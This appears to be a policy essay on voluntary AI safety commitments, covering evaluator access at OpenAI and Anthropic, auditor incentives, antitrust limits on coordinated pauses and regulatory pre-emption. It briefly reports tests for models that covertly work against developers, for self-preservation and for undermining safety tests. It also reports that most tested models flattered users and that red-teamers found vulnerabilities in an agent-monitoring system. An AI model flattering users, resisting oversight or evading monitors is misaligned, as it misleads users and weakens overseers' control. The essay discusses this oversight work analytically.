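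### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, which it also counts towards its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro. Their tasks and access differ a lot:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
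| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models, test results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
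| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training.)

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

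Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor for a weekend, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs for that weekend are outside the agreed scope. Apollo could write that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement that limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what the statement was about. A rival might guess that something was wrong, but it couldn't use that guess to justify a $1 billion penalty.

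The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but writes that the access is "nothing like employee level". The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was first on Amodei's list, and it is the one that matters most to a rival deciding whether to wait. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI concedes in its own announcement that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

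Short visits can still turn up problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But after the Hugging Face attack, three outside investigators had only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

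### What an evaluator needs

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are useful for assessing both companies. The comparisons in the table are judgements based only on the terms that have become public.

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
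|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings | Largely met | Largely met by METR; doubtful for Goodfire, whose work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can report disagreements | Partly met; the others have less access | Partly met; four assessors, but all on related questions |
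| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions limited in time and subject | Partly met | Varies; weakest for Transluce |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR depends on donations, so it has no fee to lose | The same for METR; unclear for the others |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close, apart from architecture | Not met |

METR accepts no payment from developers, though they give it access to models and free use of them. Accenture, however, has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so its Faculty business doesn't seem to meet the letter's first condition.

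The letter allows redactions that protect critical intellectual property or public safety, and Anthropic could defend many of its cuts to METR's report on those grounds. The condition would work better if someone outside the company decided which cuts qualified. The letter also calls for evaluators to have direct access to the company's board, which is how INPO finally got the plant's operator to listen at Peach Bottom.

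Even perfect access wouldn't guarantee detection. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather companies published the evidence so that researchers can develop these methods together.

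Her objection applies more to some promises than to others. An evaluator with access to the building can establish whether a company tested for four weeks, switched on its monitors, and told its rivals about an incident. But the claim that a model is aligned is a scientific one, which may be wrong even if everyone is honest. Penalties should at first attach to promises about conduct, because a large penalty for a mistaken scientific judgement would mostly lead companies to say less.

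The supply of evaluators is another limit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers. METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If it lost the trust of either company, or of the public, few organisations could replace it.

### When rivals test each other's models

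Rival developers have the staff that outside evaluators lack, and a strong motive to find faults in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August.

Anthropic looked for flattery, willingness to help with harmful requests, self-preservation and attempts to undermine safety tests. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns. All the models except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and that they often refused to answer when they might have been wrong.

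OpenAI and Anthropic each allowed the other to publish unflattering results, so such tests are possible. But they covered only models already on the market, and a test after release can't enforce a rule about what must happen before release. Neither company had promised to withdraw a model that did badly. The tests also came during a dispute, with Anthropic cutting off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over a suspected breach of its terms of use.

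Developers that test each other's models before release would need a way to protect confidential information. OpenAI, for example, could give an evaluator hidden tasks to run on Anthropic's model, and the evaluator would return only the scores. Even the scores would give OpenAI valuable information about how strong the unreleased model was, so the evaluator might report only whether it passed. A rival also has a reason to set unfair tasks, so the evaluator would need the power to reject them.

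### Who pays the checker

From 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a trial with 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants under the old rules. For the rest, chosen at random, they changed several things together:

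1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, without warning the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports were mostly due to the incentives rather than the auditors themselves.

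The plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly 28%, relative to the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Better audits had raised the chance of detection, and the state regulator imposed the penalties. It reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, so the pattern of cuts fits the deterrence condition.

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the same plants got all three. But it gives a strong reason to doubt the auditing arrangement in the White House Accord. Each company has until the end of December to hire an auditor of its choice, which is close to the system Gujarat had before the trial.

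The Standards Authority could collect fees from its members, randomly assign evaluators, and have a second team repeat a tenth of the tests. Random assignment would be hard with so few qualified organisations, and companies would want to screen outsiders before showing them secrets. A company could be allowed to reject one evaluator from a list of four, for example, but not to choose among the rest. Repeat tests are also harder for AI than for chimneys, which emit a definite quantity of dust. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended on how METR scored cheating. The second team could at least confirm that the first had followed the agreed method.

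Credit ratings show the danger of relying on a checker's reputation to keep it honest. Investors paid agencies such as Moody's for ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. The agencies argued that no fee was worth damaging their reputations. The official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another agency. AI evaluators also depend on their reputations, and so far many of them seem more idealistic than rating agencies. But if every developer needs an audit and can choose its auditor, new firms will start offering the results developers want.

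Donations avoid this problem because a developer has no fee to cut. But the developer can still decline to renew METR's access, and an evaluator without access has little to publish. This is a smaller problem, and the multi-year access commitments that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose would reduce it.

### A model in which punished promises work

A formal model gives some support to voluntary promises backed by penalties. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues model pairs of developers racing for a large prize. A developer can take precautions, or skip them to move faster and risk a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

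Suppose skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, and the prize is so large that other income hardly matters. Reaching the prize in half the time counts as twice the payoff. If *r* is the chance of disaster and the prize is worth 1, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless developer | 2(1 − *r*) | 1 − *r* |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when 0.5 is more than 1 − *r*, which means *r* is above 50%. But care spreads by imitation only if it does better on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals, which requires *r* to be above about 83%. When *r* is between these values, developers would all do better if everyone were careful, but imitation leads them to be careless.

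Punishing every careless developer would deter carelessness, but it would also slow developers down when the risk *r* is below 50%, where speed is the better choice in the model. Han and colleagues instead let developers decide whether to sign an agreement to be careful, and punish only those who sign and then break it. In the races they study, this gives good results at every level of risk, whether the punishment comes from other developers or an institution.

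Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI developers, including the assumption that violations are visible. If only half of violations are detected, the penalty has to double, as in the $1 billion example. OpenAI's current agreements include no checks for broken commitments.

The penalty in the model slows the violator down, but nobody in the industry has agreed to impose such a penalty. A chip maker could do so by delaying deliveries, and a cloud company could do so by delaying access to computing time. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but the accord does not require it to stop supplying a signatory that breaks its commitments. Punishing a big customer would also be expensive for Nvidia, and each of the other companies would prefer that somebody else bear the cost.

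The model ranks outcomes by how much developers earn, and a disaster in it harms only the developer that caused it. Speed is therefore the better choice in the model at a 30% chance of disaster. Counting outsiders' losses too would make care worthwhile at a risk well below 50%.

In the model, strategies spread through a large population, and a developer that suffers a disaster is soon replaced by others that learned from it. In reality, there are only a few frontier developers, and they may not get many chances to learn, so they would have to agree on a penalty in advance. For example, each could deposit $1 billion with a neutral trustee, who would pay it to a safety research fund if an agreed panel found a breach. A company's willingness to make the deposit would be better evidence of its intentions than another signature, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contractual penalty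 that is far larger than the other side's loss.

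## When a safety agreement restrains competition

A court might first ask whether rivals may agree to delay their products at all, before asking whether such a deposit was an excessive penalty. A developer can test its own model for an extra month without breaking competition law. But if it agrees with its main rival that both will wait, customers lose the chance to get a better model sooner from whichever company would have released first. This is true whether the companies wanted safer models or just wanted to compete less.

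### American and European law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, and they identify these in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court won't consider the reasons for them. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and an agreement among rivals to limit output is another. The plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement exists. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

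1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have done the same good, or that the harm is greater.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, which would make it illegal per se. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't object. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause even if they think they could defend it in court.

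In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, such as those that limit production or technical development. But any agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, it restricts competition no more than necessary, and substantial competition remains. Guidelines from 2023 let companies count some benefits to society as a whole if their own customers are among those who benefit. A European court might therefore give more weight than an American one to an agreement's role in preventing cyberattacks.

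### Engineers, steel pipes and diesel cars

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. When the US government sued, the society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether it was true. It held that Congress had already judged competition to be good for buyers, so even under the rule of reason, courts consider only an agreement's effects on competition.

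Suppose AI developers agree to delay a release by a month. The delay costs subscribers $50 million because they get a better model later, but it reduces the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. That saves society $1 billion on average, far more than the delay costs subscribers. A court that followed the 1978 ruling strictly would count the $50 million and ignore the $1 billion. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably forbids weighing the two, and adds that doing so is beyond the competition agencies' expertise.

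Antitrust law may still allow such agreements. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. This argument treats safety as an effect on competition, because a disaster could drive customers away from AI for years. Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets rivals accept a limit that a legitimate joint project needs. Two developers who tested their models together could perhaps agree not to release them until they had the results. A delay could also be narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered even the simplest projects, if it applied only to models that fail a danger test.

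The second case, *Allied Tube*, concerned a vote on a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were to vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and directed them at the meeting by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

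Allied Tube, the largest steel-pipe maker, replied that companies may lobby together for laws that hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the legal protection for lobbying didn't apply, because the association was a private body whose voters included companies with money at stake. Scientists had some reason to worry that burning plastic pipes would give off toxic fumes, but that didn't justify rigging the vote. The Court also recognised that private safety standards can help competition if experts judge the merits and the procedures keep interested members from biasing the result. So if the Standards Authority let its three founders outvote everyone else on a threshold that shut out an open-weight rival, the founders could face a similar lawsuit.

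The European case shows how a shared standard can limit quality. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. More fluid cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

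In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for taking part in a cartel that restricted only technical development. It had never punished a cartel of that kind before. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard opening for AdBlue tanks.

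AI developers would come close to restraining competition if they agreed to test for four weeks and also understood that nobody would test for six or advertise stronger safeguards. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as quality-fixing, according to Clubic. It makes sense for any shared release standard to be a minimum that members are explicitly free to exceed.

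### From shared warnings to a limit on progress

Hua and Belfield, in an earlier article also called *AI & Antitrust* (2021), reviewed proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. They argued that careful design could reduce much of the conflict with competition law. Newer legal analysis of the American rules supports roughly the following order, though no court has tested it for AI:

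| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share data on vulnerabilities | Low | It helps each company fix its own products and limits nobody's output |
| Use common tests | Low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Apply a common threshold | Moderate | Members hold back models that fail, and the threshold may shut out rivals |
| Release on a joint date | High | Customers can't get a model sooner from anyone |
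| Limit the pace of progress together | Highest | It restricts competition over every future model |

American agencies have already dealt with a case like the one in the first row. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, as opposed to prices, costs or business plans. Google could therefore warn OpenAI about a new jailbreak at fairly low antitrust risk. If Google added that fixing the flaw would delay its next model until March, OpenAI would also learn how long it could take over its own model.

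A threshold is riskier than a test because it determines which products reach the market. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it.

The order of the last two rows could change with the details. A deal to launch on the same day in March has no safety condition. A limit on progress would be easier to defend than such a deal if it applied only after an independent test found a danger and ended once the danger was gone.

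Felstead applies similar reasoning to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A legal duty to pause would largely remove this risk, because each company would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with its competitors.

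Most importantly, he observes that a pause needs commitments, notices, checks and penalties to work, and that all of these are also evidence of an agreement. A joint statement vague enough to be legally safe would give a rival almost no reason to wait.

A lawsuit in California may test how little coordination counts as an agreement under antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named in the suit as SpaceXAI). According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the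 companies asking the government for regulation.

The endorsements look like weak evidence of an agreement. The New Indian Express notes that none of them named a rate of progress, so nobody could say what the companies had agreed to do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure", a phrase that also appears in the open letter 1,224 employees signed that month. If the plaintiffs mean that letter, they will also have to explain how employees could commit their companies.

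### Legal protection

Developers can reduce their risk in several ways, though each covers less than they might hope.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to judge such a body under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the government in time, it also pays only actual damages instead of triple. To qualify, it has to be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals, which would be difficult if three companies controlled it. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so even if the Standards Authority qualified, a plaintiff could still sue OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the act's protection as only partial.

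Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter saying whether it would sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favourable answer can persuade a court but doesn't bind one, and private plaintiffs and states can still sue. Asking for one of these reviews seems a sensible first step for the Authority, because the founders could submit their actual rules before anybody had to follow them.

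The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They were working on a new version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center has asked the agencies to cover safety testing explicitly.

An agency can't create an antitrust exemption that no statute allows, so a general waiver would require an act of Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow waiver that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Most of this sharing is already fairly safe under antitrust law, and the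 proposal as reported doesn't cover agreements to limit AI progress.

The older Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An AI agreement would need approval from the administration of President Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

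Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although the companies claimed that federal officials had known and approved. The White House Accord's promise that companies will meet to set standards therefore doesn't protect whatever they agree to at those meetings.

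### Whether developers need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver for these talks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman took the same position on X, writing that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", as quoted in Tom's Hardware.

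Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems, and both could be right, because they were addressing different kinds of coordination. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, which belong near the top of the table. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which belongs in the last row.

The Justice Department's view is close to Lehane's. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he was considering an update to the 2014 statement and had offered to meet any developer with a concern, but that none had asked. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October 7 companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators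 for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The department published guidance on AI on December 3, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as guidance on how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was harsher, saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq also quotes Biden administration officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter opposing an exemption. Kanter argued that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

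In the Chamber's November survey of antitrust experts, almost nobody wanted Congress to create a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One expert worried about industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance seems better than an exemption for information-sharing and common tests. It probably can't make a joint limit on progress legally safe, because private plaintiffs could still sue, so developers who want such a limit need a statute.

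### The cartel criticism

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that they most want control over who can enter the market. His evidence included truck weight limits in the 1930s, which American states tended to make stricter where trucks competed more with the railways.

His reasoning fits a slowdown well. Suppose three developers each spend $40 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If all three cut this by a quarter, each saves $10 billion and keeps its place. Their 300 million users get better models later, a loss worth $120 to each user and $36 billion in total. That is more than the $30 billion the companies save, but each user's loss is too small to justify hiring a lobbyist.

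The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues against pacing on the grounds that training costs keep AI companies unprofitable, and that pacing would let them spend less without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. The first claim is out of date for Anthropic, which had two profitable quarters in a row according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). But a profitable company would also have a reason to support pacing if it saved $10 billion.

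The article's comparison with the railways is harder to answer. Railway companies that agreed on high prices kept cheating by giving secret discounts, so they lobbied for a rule that made everyone publish their rates. Embedded evaluators could similarly expose any AI developer that trained faster than agreed, so the checks that make a safety agreement credible would also keep a cartel's members from cheating.

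The critics' argument doesn't depend on anybody lying. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists" because Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited from them. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

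Supporters of pacing can reply that thresholds exempt small companies, as Hassabis' would. This addresses the fear that testing costs would crush start-ups, but not the fear that the leaders would entrench themselves. The rules would start to apply to a developer just as its models became strong enough to take the leaders' best customers. The American Conservative points to a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, to organise industries into trade associations that would keep prices high. The plan exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees, but it was still a plan for cartels. A threshold would be more convincing if the standards body paid for a newcomer's first review and had to finish it by a fixed date.

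A better reply is that a limit on the strongest models hurts the leaders most, because a rival that continues at full speed narrows their lead. A cartel would try to slow that rival too. Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers, through chip controls for example. He says the reason is security, but a wish to limit competition would also explain it.

The politics also fit Stigler's theory only partly. The New Indian Express reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, but a company that had captured its regulator would be expected to get better treatment. It also reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI killed the proposed federal self-regulator in August by calling Trump and arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. The callers had their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that would be in less urgent demand if AI development slowed.

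### Telling safety from protection

A safety agreement and a cartel could start with the same text, but they should develop differently:

| What to observe | If the aim is safety | If the aim is protection |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies the limit slows most | The leaders | Those just behind them |
| What ends a delay | Passing the tests | A date that suits the members |
| Where the saved money goes | Safety research and testing | Profits |
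| How members treat a stricter member | They let it advertise its extra testing | They press it to stop |
| How long a newcomer waits for review | As long as a founder does | Longer |

Some evidence already favours the companies. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the heads of both firms pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. A company that pauses alone loses sales to its rivals, which a cartel would not require. But a pause after a public accident may also be an attempt to limit damage to the company's reputation.

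Regulators could also offer a deal that removes the profit, such as approving a joint slowdown on condition that each company puts the money it saves into safety research. A company that mainly wanted safety should accept this fairly readily, while one that wanted the savings would look for reasons to refuse.

Changes in the market would take longer to appear. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another. If the same three companies led in the same order two years into a pacing agreement, the critics would have a stronger case. But the leaders might simply have built better models, so investigators would also need to check the review records to see whether rivals had failed the tests or were still waiting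 to take them.

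## Other unintended effects of voluntary standards

Critics of pacing accuse developers of secretly wanting less competition, but a voluntary standard can also have effects that its authors never thought about. The sociologist Robert Merton set out the classic explanation in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People who act for a purpose often get results they didn't expect, and he gave five reasons:

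- **Ignorance.** They can't know enough. The founders of a standards body don't know what next year's models will do.
- **Error.** They assume that what worked before will work again, for example by using a test written for chatbots on agents.
- **Immediate interest.** They want one result so badly that they ignore the others. A company with a launch on Friday thinks mainly about passing by Thursday.
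- **Basic values.** They feel obliged to act, so they don't ask what will follow.
- **Public prediction.** A forecast changes the behaviour it describes. If a body announces that it will tighten a threshold in June, developers may hurry to release in May.

Merton insisted that an unexpected result isn't always a bad one. He also pointed out that intentions are hard to establish afterwards, giving the example of a rider who falls off his horse and claims that he was "simply dismounting". With safety standards, people usually suspect the opposite, that a company got a result it wanted and called it an accident.

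Five effects matter most here. Somebody could quietly want each of them, and the evidence from AI itself is uneven:

| Effect | Who might want it | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-empting law | Companies the law would cover, and politicians who oppose it | Politicians offer pledges as an alternative to law; no clear case of a pledge stopping a bill |
| False assurance | Companies selling a model that passed | Safeguards have failed unexpectedly; excessive trust in a pass is inferred from other industries |
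| Training to the test | Companies whose models would otherwise fail | Documented for ability benchmarks; inferred for danger tests |
| Displacement | Companies that gain most from internal use | Harm before release is documented; that release rules cause more of it is inferred |
| Levelling down | Companies that now do more than the minimum | Inferred |

### Pre-empting law

The public has to spend time and money to get a law passed, because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can take advantage of this by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

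Voluntary testing can remove the public's incentive to campaign for a statute, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. In the example, each week of testing is worth $1 billion to the public, the statute would require eight weeks, and campaigning for it would cost $3 billion. If companies would do no testing without the statute, the public would gain $5 billion overall from the campaign. If they already test for five weeks, the statute would add only three weeks, worth $3 billion, and the public would gain nothing after paying for the campaign.

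| Cost of a campaign | Public's net gain from a statute | Weeks of testing that avert it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $7 billion | 7 |
| $3 billion | $5 billion | 5 |
| $6 billion | $2 billion | 2 |
| $9 billion | None | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the public does as well as it would under the statute, because it saves the cost of the campaign. The companies do better because they test less and don't have to lobby. But the voluntary standard is weakest where the public finds it hardest to organise.

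Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea by using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their toxic releases more where membership was higher. Conservation groups could also have influenced companies in other ways, such as bad publicity, so the data are better evidence that pressure works than that companies were trying to prevent regulation.

The public benefits only if it judges the voluntary standard correctly and companies keep testing after legislators lose interest. If companies claim five weeks of testing but do two, the public has given up a statute worth $5 billion for a standard worth $2 billion. Given what happened with Responsible Care, neither condition is safe to assume. Even a sincere voluntary standard can cause delays. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later economic model, finds that the possibility of self-regulation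 does so, although it saves administrative costs.

People seem to respond to voluntary programmes as the theory predicts. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation, especially if every company in the industry had joined.

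### The Accord and the stalled bills

The White House Accord looks at first like a clear case of pre-emption. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" on the day he signed it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress introduced bills with mandatory safeguards (Alaska Native News, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*).

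The timing fits less well. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in mid-September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of September 29. The companies signed the Accord later that day. The administration had also fought legislation before the Accord existed. In February it called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

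The 2023 pledge didn't prevent government action either. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, recalls that the White House knew promises alone would not be enough. President Biden therefore followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

The Accord also doesn't seem to have satisfied voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But in early December lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the core of a bill (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Neither majority is close to the two thirds needed to override a veto.

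If the threat of a law has grown, the economic model predicts that companies will commit to more voluntarily. The Accord's signatories did agree to their first deadlines a month after the election, though the White House may have wanted dates for its own reasons. It is plausible that voluntary standards pre-empt AI laws, but so far this is unproven. Opponents of legislation cite the pledges, but they were already blocking bills without that argument.

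### When a pledge becomes the draft of a law

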